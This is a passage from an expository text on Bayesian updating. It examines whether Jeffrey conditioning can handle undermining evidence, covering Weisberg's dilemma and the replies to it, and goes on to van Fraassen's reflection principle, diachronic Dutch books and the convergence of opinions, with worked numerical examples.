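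The rule goes wrong because it treats the columnist's 0.10 as evidence against X, when it only reflects the number of candidates. If both people began with the same prior, the reader should divide the columnist's odds by the prior odds, then multiply their own odds by the result. Here the columnist's odds equal the prior odds, so the factor is 1 and the reader's odds stay the same. With two candidates and a shared prior of 1/2, the division makes no difference, and multiplicative pooling is right as long as the two people's evidence is independent given the outcome. If they have read the same polls, multiplying counts those polls twice, much as Garber's observer counts the same glimpse twice.

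Order can also matter when several people combine their opinions into one and update on shared evidence. Statisticians call a method of combining opinions *externally Bayesian* if the result is the same whether the people combine first or update first. Wagner (2010) proved that a method has this property exactly when it commutes with Jeffrey conditioning on inputs expressed as Bayes factors, the ratios of new to old odds.

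For instance, two people with credences of 0.20 and 0.50 could take the geometric mean of their odds, which is 1 to 2. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 4 then raises the group's odds to 2 to 1, a credence of 0.67. If each person updates first, their odds are 1 to 1 and 4 to 1, and the geometric mean is still 2 to 1. Averaging the credences instead gives 0.68 if they combine first and 0.65 if they update first. But the geometric mean fails Pettigrew and Weisberg's test, which is about one person taking in a series of opinions. The two cases differ because members of the group share a single piece of evidence, which should count once, while the reader treats each column as a further piece of evidence.

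## Can a Jeffrey update be undermined later?

A Bayes factor depends partly on a person's other beliefs, and those beliefs may change after the person has used it. Suppose a shopper glimpses a hat and becomes fairly confident that it is red. If she then learns that the lamp above it gives red light, which would make almost any hat look red, she should lose the confidence that the glimpse gave her, although she has learned nothing about the hat itself. Philosophers call this kind of evidence an *undermining* or *undercutting* defeater. A label reading "brown" would be a *rebutting* defeater, because it counts directly against the hat being red.

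Undermining is one part of *confirmational holism*, the view that what an experience supports depends on background beliefs. In *The Art of Learning*, Konek describes someone who feels a tingling in their left arm and fears a heart attack. A stranger points out that they have been leaning on their left elbow for an hour, which can pinch a nerve. Before the tingling, the leaning had no bearing on whether they would have a heart attack, but now it is a good reason to worry less about one.

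David Christensen argued in 1992 that experience always affects people's credences through their background beliefs. He complained that Jeffrey's rule leaves this step out, since it starts from the credences that the experience has already produced. Jonathan Weisberg made the more serious charge in 2009 that the rule doesn't allow for undermining at all.

### Why independence survives the update

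Before she looks, the shopper thinks that the colour of the hat has nothing to do with the light. Let L be "the light is red", and let the cells be "the hat is red" and "the hat is not red". Independence means that p(L|Ei) = p(L) for each cell Ei. The proof that a rigid update preserves it has three steps:

1. By rigidity, q(L|Ei) = p(L|Ei) = p(L) for every cell.
2. By the law of total probability, q(L) is the average of these values, weighted by the new credences in the cells. They are all equal to p(L), so q(L) = p(L).
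3. Therefore q(L|Ei) = q(L), and L is still independent of every cell.

Independence is symmetric, so q(Ei|L) = q(Ei) as well. If the shopper later becomes certain that the light is red and conditionalizes on this, her credence that the hat is red will not change.

Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.5 that the hat is red and 0.1 that the light is red. The glimpse raises her credence in a red hat to 5/6 (about 0.83). Jeffrey's rule, applied to the two cells, then gives a credence of 0.083 that both the hat and the light are red, and 0.017 that only the light is. When she learns that the light is red, her credence in a red hat should go back to 0.5, but conditioning gives 0.083/0.100, which is still 0.83.

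The proof also applies to later evidence that should strengthen an update. Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, mentions a drug that makes colour vision especially reliable. Someone who learns that they had taken it before seeing a green bicycle should become more confident that the bicycle is green, but Jeffrey conditioning won't allow this if the drug and the colour were independent beforehand. Ordinary conditionalization doesn't allow undermining either, since later evidence cannot lower a credence of 1.

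### Weisberg's dilemma

Weisberg presented the problem as a conflict between holism and commutativity. If the shopper discovers that the light is red before she looks at the hat, any hat would look red to her, so the glimpse has a Bayes factor of 1 and her credence stays at 0.5. If she gets the same two pieces of evidence in the opposite order, she ends at 0.83.

With these cells, she can make the two orders agree by using the same Bayes factor for the glimpse in both. When she looked first, her odds on a red hat rose from 1:1 to 5:1, a factor of 5. If she uses 5 again when she already knows that the light is red, her probability for a red hat ends at 0.83 in either order. But then she trusts the hat's red appearance as much as she did before she knew about the light. The order makes no difference only if the factor ignores her background beliefs.

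Weisberg thought this conflict was only a symptom of a deeper problem. He argued that strict and Jeffrey conditioning are both "inherently anti-holistic", because a rigid update cannot make a proposition relevant to a cell if it was irrelevant before.

### The wrong cells

Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replied that Weisberg applied the rule to a partition on which rigidity plainly fails. We can check this by comparing how likely the glimpse was in each light, given one of the cells. Suppose that in normal light a red hat would look as this one did 90 per cent of the time, and a hat of another colour 10 per cent, because the glimpse was brief. Under a red light, any hat would look that way 90 per cent of the time. If the hat is not red, the glimpse was therefore nine times as likely under a red light as under a normal one. The shopper's credence in a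 red light, given that the hat isn't red, should rise from 0.1 to 0.5, but rigidity requires it to stay at 0.1.

To get the right credences, we multiply her old credence in each of the four combinations by the probability of the glimpse given that combination, then divide each product by their total, 0.54. The last column gives the results.

| | Before the glimpse | Jeffrey's rule, cells "red" and "not red" | Jeffrey's rule, four cells |
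|---|---|---|---|
| Hat red, light normal | 0.450 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Hat red, light red | 0.050 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Hat not red, light normal | 0.450 | 0.150 | 0.083 |
| Hat not red, light red | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.083 |
| Credence in a red hat | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Credence in a red hat, given a red light | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The shopper avoids both halves of the dilemma if she uses the four combinations as cells. The glimpse then leads her to give them the credences in the last column, and Jeffrey's rule extends these to her other opinions. When she learns that the light is red, her credence in a red hat returns to 0.5. The order of the evidence no longer matters either, because the Bayes factors of the glimpse for the four combinations are in the ratio 9:9:1:9, and she can use this ratio whether she sees the hat or learns about the light first.

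The rule gives the same results with two cells as with four, because the glimpse multiplied three of her credences by the same number. The two cells are "the light is normal and the hat is not red" and its negation, and her credence in the first falls from 0.45 to 0.083. This partition is as simple as Weisberg's, though few people would think of it first.

*Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2014) offers a more modest defence. Weisberg's central example concerned a jelly bean in a room that turns out to have red-tinted light, and his argument requires *every* new credence to be rigid on the cells "red" and "not red". But someone who wants to update a single proposition needs rigidity only for that one. Suppose the shopper thinks her sister will like the hat with probability 0.6 if it is red and 0.1 if it is not, whatever the light in the shop. Her new credence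 that her sister will like it is then (5/6 × 0.6) + (1/6 × 0.1), or about 0.52, which is correct. She should not use the same two cells to update her credence about the light, because they would give the wrong answer.

This works for the shopper's current beliefs, but it doesn't prepare her for later evidence. When she learns that the light is red, her credence that her sister will like the hat should fall to 0.35, and she can calculate this only if she also has the right credence in a red hat given a red light. The jelly bean paper accepts that two of Weisberg's other problems, about commutativity and the source of the inputs, remain, and argues that they become more pressing once we recognize the importance of background information.

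### Richer inputs

Miller traces the finer cells to Jeffrey himself, though they can look like a device invented to escape the objection. When an experience affects several propositions that do not exclude one another, *The Logic of Decision* proposes forming one cell for each combination of the propositions and their negations. For instance, after glimpsing a ball, someone might have a credence of 0.7 that it is red and 0.9 that it is spherical. The probability axioms allow any credence from 0.6 to 0.7 that it is both, so the person has to choose one before applying the rule.

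Miller therefore distinguishes between changes that come directly from experience and changes that a person works out by conditioning. Rigidity restricts only the second kind. The new connection between the hat's colour and the light can arise in the first kind, when the shopper sets her credences in the four cells. Lange argued similarly in 2024 that the proper partition is the one that captures the direct impact of the evidence.

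Weisberg anticipated this reply and accepted that it gives the right results, but he had two complaints. One is that it requires a great many cells, because so many things could undermine a belief about a colour. Ten possible underminers, plus the colour itself, give 2,048 combinations. In practice the shopper could reduce these to three cells: the look is untrustworthy, it is trustworthy and the hat is red, or it is trustworthy and the hat is not red. Learning about a red lamp, a drug or a fault in her eyes would then raise her credence in the first cell and so lower her credence that the hat is red. This simplification is safe as long as each of these faults was about equally likely to produce the look she had. A fault that was much more likely than the others to produce it needs its own cell.

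Weisberg's other complaint is more troubling. To set her credences in the four cells, the shopper must already have combined the look of the hat with what she knows about lamps. In a passage that Miller quotes, Weisberg calls this "precisely the kind of work our update rule was supposed to do". Miller answers that no form of conditioning does this work. Conditioning operates on credences, so a person always has to turn an experience into credences first. This is a fair defence of Jeffrey's rule in comparison with ordinary conditionalization. But it also confirms Christensen's complaint, because the rule leaves out the stage at which background beliefs matter most.

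### Does the shopper know that she looked?

Huber (2014) raises another objection to Weisberg's example in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*. Sophia's credence that a sock is red rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when she looks at it. She then learns that the lighting makes all socks look red, and her credence is supposed to fall back to 0.1. Huber argues that using only the cells "red" and "not red" assumes that the experience had no other direct effect on her opinions. So unless she already had an opinion about how she would become more confident, she has none now. For all she believes, she might have heard about the sock from a friend, or her new confidence might be a lapse of rationality. Learning about the lighting therefore gives her no reason to lower her credence.

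The same is true of the shopper. If she found herself 0.83 confident that the hat was red, with no idea why, a red lamp would give her no reason to change her mind. But she knows that she looked, and this makes the lamp relevant to the hat's color. Huber concludes that anything that can undermine an experience must be affected by that experience, directly or indirectly.

An underminer can be "affected" in this sense even if her credence in it stays the same, because, as Huber points out, several effects can cancel out. For example, the glimpse could leave her credence that a lamp distorts colours at random unchanged, yet make that hypothesis relevant to the colour of the hat. Gallow's rule grew out of a case of this kind.

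### Evidence that depends on a theory

In *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, Gallow agreed with Weisberg that neither form of conditioning can accommodate holism, and proposed a new rule. In his example, Sabeen looks at a cube that is equally likely to be red or green. The light is normal with probability 0.9. Otherwise it is a trick light, which is equally likely to make the cube look red or green whatever its actual colour. A coin toss determined the cube's colour and a die roll determined the lighting, so colour and lighting are independent. The cube looks red.

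Gallow holds that this experience gives her different evidence in different lights. If the light is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red. If it is a trick light, she has no evidence about the colour at all. The input is therefore a list of pairs, each consisting of a background theory Ti and the evidence Ei that she has if that theory is true. Within each theory she conditionalizes on its evidence, and she then averages the results using her old credences in the theories:

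q(A) = p(T1) p(A|T1 and E1) + ... + p(Tn) p(A|Tn and En).

Sabeen's credence in a red cube becomes (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95. If she then learns that the light is a trick one, her credence drops to 0.5.

Sabeen could not get this result by conditionalizing on "if the light is normal, the cube is red", read as a statement that is false only if the light is normal and the cube is green. Gallow thinks Wagner's reply implicitly suggests doing so. Conditionalizing this way would raise her credence in a trick light from 0.10 to 0.18, and a green look would raise it by the same amount. A bookie who knew this could sell her a bet for $99 that pays $110 if the lighting is normal, then buy it back for $90 afterwards, whichever colour she saw. The shopper was right to become more confident that the light was red, because a red lamp makes hats look red, but Sabeen's trick light has no tendency to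 make things look red, so her credence in it should not rise.

Jeffrey's rule gives the right answer if Sabeen uses the cells "normal light and red cube", "normal light and green cube" and "trick light", with new credences of 0.9, 0 and 0.1. Huber shows that Gallow's rule is always a case of Jeffrey's, on a partition that divides each theory into a part where its evidence is true and a part where it is false. Miller's later paper, *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning*, concludes that Gallow's rule is itself rigid and not a rival to Jeffrey's. This is correct, but almost any change of mind fits Jeffrey's formula on some partition, so it proves less than it may seem to. Gallow's rule still adds something, because it derives the credences 0.9, 0 and 0.1 from Sabeen's old credences and an account of what the look would show in each light, whereas Jeffrey's rule takes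 them as inputs.

In its simple form, however, the rule never changes a credence in a background theory. The shopper would keep a credence of 0.10 in a red light after the hat looked red, although it should rise to 0.17. Gallow's revised rule multiplies each theory's credence by a factor for how well it predicted the evidence that the theories agree on, in this case that the hat looked red. This gives the right credence in a red light. But the rule also makes each theory's evidence certain given that theory. If the shopper treats "the hat is red" as her evidence in normal light, the revised rule gives a credence of 0.92 in a red hat instead of 0.83, because it ignores the possibility that she misjudged the colour. To allow for this, she would have to add "the light is normal, but I misjudged the colour" as another theory.

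Applying the rule to a series of experiences can also give different results depending on their order. Gallow avoids this by having the person keep their initial credences and a record of all their theory-dependent evidence, and work out their current credences from these each time. This demands more than Jeffrey's rule, which requires only the person's latest credences and the new input.

One could instead conditionalize on "the cube appears red", which gives Sabeen the same 0.95. Gallow objects that this statement can be undermined too, for example if she learns that a drug has made her an unreliable judge of how things appear. She could retreat to "the cube appears to appear red", but a holist would look for an underminer of that as well. Gallow claims only that a theory of updating should be able to allow for such underminers, not that they exist.

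### The chance of having that very experience

Under Konek's rule, a person who has had an experience instead estimates, for each possible world, the chance of having had *that very experience* if that world were actual. They multiply their old credence in each world by this estimate and divide by the sum of these products. The percentages in the hat example were such estimates, so the rule gives the shopper exactly the credences in the four-cell column.

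In the example of the tingling arm, the prior credence in a heart attack is 0.001 and the prior credence in having leaned on the elbow is 0.5, and the two are independent. The tingling makes the person 0.99 sure that they are about to have a heart attack. Konek asks how likely such an experience would be. The estimates are 0.99 for someone about to have a heart attack, 0.10 for someone who has only leaned on their elbow, and 0.01 for someone who has done neither. With these estimates, the credence in a heart attack should be about 0.018, and the credence in having leaned on the elbow rises to 0.90. If the person then learns that they did lean on it, their credence in a heart attack should fall to about 0.010. If they learn that they did not, it should rise to about 0.09.

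Konek's rule therefore corrects an immediate reaction that Jeffrey's rule would accept as an input. It can do the same in the pathologist's case. Suppose her credences were 1/2 and 1/4 in the two kinds of cancer and 1/4 in a benign tumour, and looking through the microscope moves them to 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. If she thinks the experience was equally likely with either kind of cancer and three times as likely with a benign tumour, the two rules agree. If she thinks it was twice as likely with the first kind of cancer as with the second, and three times as likely with a benign tumour as with the second, Konek's rule gives 1/2, 1/8 and 3/8 instead.

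The two rules agree when two conditions hold. First, the experience must have had the same estimated chance in every world within a cell, which amounts to rigidity. Second, the ratios of these chances between cells must match the Bayes factors implied by the person's immediate reaction. Undermining breaks the first condition because the underminer makes some worlds in a cell likelier than others to produce the experience.

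A later experience can also strengthen the support an earlier one gives. Konek describes Aamilah, who tosses a coin in the dark, gets a faint impression of heads, and becomes 0.8 confident that it landed heads. On the second toss she gets a faint impression of tails. If her eyes were useless in that light, she would probably have had the same impression twice, so the difference suggests she can see a little. With Konek's figures, her credence that the first toss landed heads rises to 0.94.

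Konek supports the rule with an accuracy argument. If a person's credences over a lifetime do not fit the rule, some series that does fit it has a higher expected total accuracy, whatever the true chances are. The proof covers finitely many possibilities and uses measures of error that are bounded, continuous and strictly proper. These include squared error, so the argument does not depend on the logarithmic measure that Levinstein recommended.

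The rule's weakness is that it relies on estimates of how likely an experience would have been in each possible world. Making them is very close to the retrospective conditioning that Diaconis and Zabell thought extremely difficult. The listener who recognized Gielgud, for example, probably cannot say how likely she would have been to hear what she did if the reader had been Olivier. Konek replies that people only have to update *as if* they had made such estimates, much as someone catching a ball behaves as if they had calculated its path. This makes the rule easier to follow but harder to use as a check, because people cannot examine estimates they cannot state.

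Konek's rule also permits many different estimates for the same experience, as long as they are consistent with one another and with the principle that credences should follow known chances. Konek sees this as a middle position between ordinary conditionalization, which leaves no choice, and Jeffrey's later view, which leaves a great deal of choice. The restrictions make a real difference only if there are interesting limits on what the chances could be. Without such limits, the rule permits every change of credence over finitely many worlds that does not raise any credence from 0.

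### How far the objection reaches

Weisberg treats Jeffrey's rule as a general account of learning from experience, which must either cover every case or be rejected. But Miller notes that Jeffrey treated rigidity as a condition for using the rule. On that reading, the proof that rigidity preserves independence provides a useful test. If a person can think of something that was irrelevant to a cell of the partition before the update but would now make them doubt that cell, rigidity has failed for that partition. Huber accordingly holds that undermining may affect the rule's "applicability" but not its "validity".

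Konek argues that almost every experience creates new underminers, so that rigidity "plausibly never holds". That is probably right about partitions such as "red" and "not red", if rigidity must cover every proposition, including those about the lamp and the shopper's eyes. But the failure of rigidity matters little for most purposes. Suppose the shopper's prior credence in a red light was 0.01 instead of 0.10. The glimpse should then raise her credence in a red hat to 0.89 and her credence in a red light to 0.018. A Jeffrey update on "red" and "not red" leaves her credence in a red light at 0.010, which is off by less than one percentage point, and the error does not affect her opinions about whether her sister will like the hat.

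The error becomes serious only if she learns that the light *is* red. She should then drop to 0.5, but if she used only the two original cells, she stays at 0.89, however improbable a red light seemed beforehand. To correct this, she has to return to the credences she held before the glimpse and update again with cells that mention the light. She must therefore remember that her confidence came from looking at the hat, which her credence of 0.89 doesn't record. The objection doesn't refute Jeffrey's rule, since coherence still requires the formula wherever rigidity holds, but it shows that a person who keeps only their latest credences in the obvious cells may be unable to correct them when their grounds are undermined.

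## What limits remain when no updating rule applies?

The shopper who glimpsed the hat could at least name some cells, but not every change of opinion allows that. A museum curator has a credence of 0.60 that a painting is genuine, and she will think about it overnight and look again tomorrow. By then, her opinions about the brushwork, the date, the dealer's honesty and her own eye for this painter may all have shifted together, and she may be certain of nothing new. The only partition sure to be rigid has a single world in each cell, so Jeffrey's rule would need her new credence in every world as input.

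Coherence applies separately to the curator's credences today and her credences tomorrow. Some radical probabilists also require today's credence to equal today's expectation of tomorrow's. To find this expectation, the curator lists the credences she might have tomorrow, multiplies each by how likely she now thinks it is, and adds the results. The statistician Michael Goldstein stated this constraint in 1983. Bas van Fraassen defended a stricter version in 1984 and called it *reflection*, a name that philosophers now use for both.

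### The price of a foreseen change

Suppose the curator thinks her credence tomorrow will be either 0.80 or 0.30, with equal probability. Her expected credence tomorrow is then 0.55, below her current 0.60. A bookie who knows only these figures can offer her two bets that she regards as fair.

| The curator's trades | Credence tomorrow is 0.80 | Credence tomorrow is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a $1 ticket on "genuine" for $0.60 today and sells it at her new price tomorrow | +$0.20 | −$0.30 |
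| Sells, for $0.25, a ticket paying $0.50 if her credence tomorrow is 0.80 | −$0.25 | +$0.25 |
| Total | −$0.05 | −$0.05 |

The loss equals the gap between 0.60 and 0.55. If she instead gave 0.80 a probability of 0.60, her expectation would be 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60, and the loss would disappear. The bookie doesn't need to know what might change her mind, and nobody has to find out whether the painting is genuine.

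Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, derived the constraint from the theory of arbitrage, which studies when a trader can profit without risk. Suppose an apple costs $1 today and an orange $3, while tomorrow an orange will cost $1 and an apple either $1 or $2. A trader can sell an orange today for delivery tomorrow, buy two apples and keep the remaining dollar. Tomorrow, the trader can exchange one apple for the orange even if apples cost only $1. Skyrms shows that such trades are impossible exactly when today's prices are a weighted sum, with no negative weights, of the prices possible tomorrow. For tickets that pay $1, and money that keeps its value overnight, the weights must also add up to 1, so today's prices are a weighted average of tomorrow's possible prices.

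The same weighted average has to work for all her credences. Suppose the curator's credence is 0.60 that the painting is genuine and 0.30 that the museum will buy it. Tomorrow these credences will be either 0.80 and 0.70 or 0.30 and 0.20. Each of today's credences lies between its two possible values, but no single set of weights produces both. If she buys a ticket on "genuine" for $0.60 and sells one on the purchase for $0.30, she has spent a net $0.30. Tomorrow the first ticket will be worth only $0.10 more to her than the second in either case, so she loses $0.20. She is open to this loss even if she has no opinion about which change is more likely.

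If she does have credences about her own future credences, Skyrms's argument gives a more exact result. Consider a ticket that pays $1 if her credence tomorrow is 0.80, and another that pays $1 if her credence is 0.80 *and* the painting is genuine. Tomorrow either both tickets will be worthless, or the first will be worth $1 and the second $0.80. The second is worth 0.80 times the first in every case, so it must cost 0.80 times as much today. Her credence that the painting is genuine, given that her credence tomorrow will be 0.80, must therefore be 0.80. This is van Fraassen's version of the constraint. Her credences today then look like this:

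| | Genuine | Not genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence tomorrow is 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Credence tomorrow is 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The averaging constraint follows from van Fraassen's version but does not imply it. If the four central entries were 0.42, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.22, the curator's expectation would still be 0.60, but she would think the painting only 0.70 likely to be genuine given that she came to believe it genuine to degree 0.80, so she would expect to overreact. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) sets out the bets that exploit this, which are the same as those used against someone who plans not to conditionalize. Here the curator would lose $0.06 whatever happened.

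Some philosophers distrust credences about one's own credences. Skyrms thinks they may be *less* problematic than ordinary ones, because the curator's credence will be known tomorrow, whereas the painter of the picture may never be known. He also reverses the usual order of the Dutch book arguments by treating the additivity of credences as a special case of the constraint on changing them. In the example of the three tickets, the ticket on "A or B" must cost as much as the other two together because it will be worth as much as they are once the truth is known.

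### The inputs must average out

A person can follow an updating rule and still violate the constraint. Suppose a cloth is either violet or green, and someone's credence that it is violet is 0.40. Their credence that it will sell is 0.80 if it is violet and 0.40 if it is green, so their overall credence in a sale is 0.56. They expect that seeing the cloth by candlelight will change their credence in violet to either 0.70 or 0.20. If they then update by Jeffrey's rule, their credence in a sale will be 0.68 or 0.48, respectively.

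If they give the first outcome a probability of 0.40, their expected credence in violet is 0.40 and their expected credence in a sale is 0.56, as required. If they think the two outcomes equally likely, the expectations are 0.45 and 0.58, and they are open to a sure loss even though they have followed Jeffrey's rule.

Under Jeffrey's rule, the old conditional probabilities p(A|Ei) stay fixed, so the expected value of q(A) is the sum of these probabilities weighted by the expected values of q(Ei). This sum equals p(A) for every proposition A exactly when the expected value of each input q(Ei) is p(Ei), the person's present credence in that cell.

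The same holds for ordinary conditionalization. If the person expects daylight to reveal the colour, they should have credence 0.40 that they will become certain it is violet. If they instead think the shop's lighting will convince them it is violet half the time, their expected credence in a sale is 0.60, not 0.56. Conditionalization satisfies the constraint for people who expect to become certain only of truths, as textbook examples usually assume.

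Freya, the microbiologist, would also have violated the constraint if she had known that her first inspection would lower her credence in the characteristic from 0.875 to 0.7. She would have had to lower her credence at once or distrust the inspection. She could not have detected the violation using Jeffrey's rule alone.

### A drug, a dinner and ten drinks

Sometimes a person foresees a change in their credences that they have good reason not to trust. Briggs collects several counterexamples to reflection. In one, from David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 0.99 confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. According to reflection, someone who is certain that they will take LSQ should be 0.99 confident now that they can fly. In another, from William Talbott, someone eating spaghetti knows that they will eventually forget this dinner and remember only that they have spaghetti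 one evening in ten. Their credence that they had spaghetti this evening will then be 0.10, but they should not lower it to 0.10 while the spaghetti is in front of them.

Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, describes someone who knows that after ten drinks they would be sure they could drive safely. Today they are almost certain that they could not, even supposing they came to feel sure. Maher denies that rationality requires reflection, but thinks it is irrational, under suitable conditions, to *carry out* a change that violates it. The drinker should keep today's opinion of drunk driving and avoid getting drunk enough to abandon it.

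In an example from Frank Arntzenius, monks toss a coin to decide whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If the traveller goes by sea, the monks will replace their memories of the sea with memories of the mountains on arrival. A traveller on the mountain path knows which way they are going, but also knows that they will be only 0.5 confident of it later, because they would have the same memories either way. Their credence will fall from 1 to 0.5 even though nothing will happen to their memory.

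Another example that Briggs takes from Maher concerns a persuasive magician, Persi. You are 0.90 confident that he knows how a fair coin landed, but you know that he will make you certain that he does. If he convinces you that it landed heads, your present credences imply a probability of 0.90 + (0.10 × 0.5) = 0.95 for heads, not 1. Your credence in heads still satisfies the averaging constraint, because he is equally likely to convince you of heads or tails. But your credence that he knows the result violates it, because it is 0.90 now and will be 1.

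The least convincing example, from Luc Bovens, is a scientist in a small town who believes she has made a great discovery. Most such scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs holds that expecting evidence against a hypothesis isn't the same as having it, so the scientist should stand by her hypothesis. But she already has the record of other scientists as evidence. Suppose she is 0.80 confident that good evidence will lower her credence to 0.01. Even if she would otherwise become certain of the hypothesis, her expected future credence is only (0.80 × 0.01) + (0.20 × 1), or about 0.21. If her credence today is 0.90, she must think that she is an exception to the pattern or that the later evidence will mislead her.

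### Changes that count as learning

The counterexamples also threaten the Dutch book argument for conditionalization, since a similar argument supports reflection. A person who is about to take LSQ would sell a ticket that pays $1 if they can fly for almost nothing today, then buy it back for $0.99 after taking the drug. They are sure to lose money, but there is nothing wrong with their present opinions. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, reports that some philosophers conclude that all Dutch book arguments over time are flawed, while others look for a difference between the arguments for conditionalization and reflection.

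Christensen takes the first course. He compares a person whose credences at different times don't fit together to two people who disagree without either being inconsistent. Briggs replies that people could not make inferences or plans if their earlier and later opinions were as unrelated as those of two strangers. Briggs distinguishes two faults that a Dutch book can reveal. Someone who plans not to conditionalize is incoherent, while someone who violates reflection may only have *self-doubt*, a reasonable suspicion that their future opinions will be unreliable.

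Briggs accordingly limits reflection to people who are certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence. Given that certainty and some idealizing assumptions, such as perfect knowledge of one's own credences, reflection follows from the axioms of probability. People who are nearly certain should come close to satisfying it. If someone gives a probability of 0.05 to a mishap, such as being drugged or having a memory lapse, and otherwise expects to respond properly to true evidence, their expected future credence in any proposition can differ from their present one by at most 0.05.

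Forgetting may need its own principle. Spohn's *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023) keeps van Fraassen's forward-looking principle for learning and other favourable changes, and adds a backward-looking one for forgetting. In the spaghetti example, the backward-looking principle would naturally imply that the diner should later trust their earlier opinion. If they find a note in their own handwriting saying they were certain they were eating spaghetti that evening, they should raise their credence from 0.10.

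In replying to the counterexamples, van Fraassen (1995) generalized the principle and defended it without relying on Dutch books. He compared the counterexamples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disorder his mind. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, as someone about to take LSQ might give a friend their wallet. He did not adopt beforehand the opinions he expected to have while hearing the song.

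Briggs's restriction doesn't help the curator, because she might not become certain of any evidence. She could say that reflection applies to changes she regards as learning, but she cannot show that tomorrow's change is learning by saying what she will learn. *Superconditioning* (2024) addresses this problem by proving that a change of credences can be represented as conditioning in a larger space if and only if a general form of reflection holds.

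In the curator's table, adding her possible credences tomorrow to the list of worlds produces a larger space, in which conditionalizing on "my credence tomorrow is 0.80" gives "genuine" a probability of 0.80. The columns add up to her present credences only because her possible new credences average out to them. Diaconis and Zabell's theorem about larger spaces concerned a single new set of credences, and for finitely many worlds it ruled out only raising a credence from 0. Reflection also limits how likely someone can think each change is. Since the curator's credence today is 0.60, she can be at most 0.60/0.80, or 3/4, confident that it will be 0.80 or higher tomorrow. If she were more confident, her expected credence tomorrow would be above 0.60 even if every other possibility took her to 0.

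Reflection still constrains people when it is treated as the mark of learning. A person who violates it can always say that the change won't be learning, but this is a substantial concession. The curator cannot consistently say that a night's thought will improve her judgment, that it will probably leave her more confident on balance, and that she is right to stay at 0.60 for now. If she gives up the first claim, she has no reason to act on tomorrow's opinion instead of today's.

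### How far Jeffrey went

Jeffrey gives reflection a smaller role than Skyrms does. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey took a person's old and new credences as given and asked when conditionalizing is consistent with "static coherence", meaning the axioms of probability at a single time. That approach allows the curator to hold a credence of 0.60 today while expecting 0.55 tomorrow.

Five years later, in *Conditioning, kinematics, and exchangeability* (1988), he wrote that his rule is "pretty nearly equivalent" to ordinary conditioning on an "extraordinary proposition", namely that one's new probability for E has a certain value. The equivalence is exact if two conditions hold. Suppose the value is 0.70. The first condition is that the person's old credence in E, given that their new credence in E will be 0.70, is 0.70, which is van Fraassen's version of reflection. The second is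 that the new credence is irrelevant to every other proposition given E, and also given not E, which is the assumption Armendt needed for his Dutch book. Conditioning on the extraordinary proposition then gives any proposition A the probability 0.70 × p(A|E) + 0.30 × p(A|not E), as Jeffrey's rule does.

This suggests that reflection, like rigidity, holds for some changes and not for others. Skyrms goes further by treating coherence over time as fundamental, and he presents this as an investigation within Jeffrey's radical probabilism. He agrees with Jeffrey that coherence supports Jeffrey's rule only where rigidity holds, but thinks that a change without a useful rigid partition must still pass the averaging test. Jeffrey's texts allow this view but do not require it. The counterexamples support the modest reading, since the drinker and the diner are coherent people who rightly expect to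 violate reflection.

### Why opinions should settle

Suppose the curator keeps thinking about the painting, and each day her credence equals her expectation of her credence the next day. Mathematicians call such a sequence a *martingale*. The martingale convergence theorem implies that she must be certain in advance that her credence will converge to some value.

A trading argument explains why the curator gives a credence of 0 to endless swings in her price for a $1 ticket on "genuine". Suppose a trader buys a ticket from her whenever the price falls to $0.40 or less, and sells it back when the price next reaches $0.60 or more. Each completed round earns the trader at least $0.20. The trader's only risk is being left with a last ticket, bought for at most $0.40, that can never be sold back at a profit. By the curator's own credences, every trade is fair, so the trader's expected gain is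 zero. The expected number of completed rounds, multiplied by $0.20, can therefore be at most $0.40. So she expects at most two rounds, however long she keeps thinking, and gives a credence of 0 to the price crossing this gap forever. The same argument works for any other pair of prices, so it applies to swings of any size.

The last step combines infinitely many propositions with credence 0, one for each pair of prices, so it uses additivity for infinite collections, which de Finetti did not accept. Skyrms reports that a version of the theorem holds under a weaker assumption closer to de Finetti's approach, and credits the result to Zabell's *It All Adds Up* (2002).

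The theorem concerns what the curator expects, so it does not guarantee that her opinion will settle, that it will settle on the truth, or that it will come close to 0 or 1. If she learns nothing more, she can stay at 0.60 for good. But she can use the constraint to check her own record. If her credence is 0.20, she can be at most 1/4 confident that it will be 0.80 or more the next day, and the same limit applies to a fall from 0.80 to 0.20. She should therefore have given ten such swings in a row a probability of less than one in a million. No single swing is incoherent, but someone whose diary contains ten of them has strong evidence that they were not simply learning.

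### Do two people come to agree?

Two people can each settle on an opinion without settling on the same one. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about people who conditionalize on the same evidence. If neither gives probability 0 to anything the other thinks possible, each is certain that their opinions about the future course of the evidence will come close together and stay close.

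Suppose a coin has either a 75 or a 25 per cent chance of landing heads. One person has a credence of 0.90 that it favours heads, and another has 0.10. They watch the same tosses, three quarters of which land heads.

| Tosses so far | First person: coin favours heads | Second person: coin favours heads | First person: next toss lands heads | Second person: next toss lands heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
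| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.988 | 0.50 | 0.744 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.749 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.750 | 0.749 |

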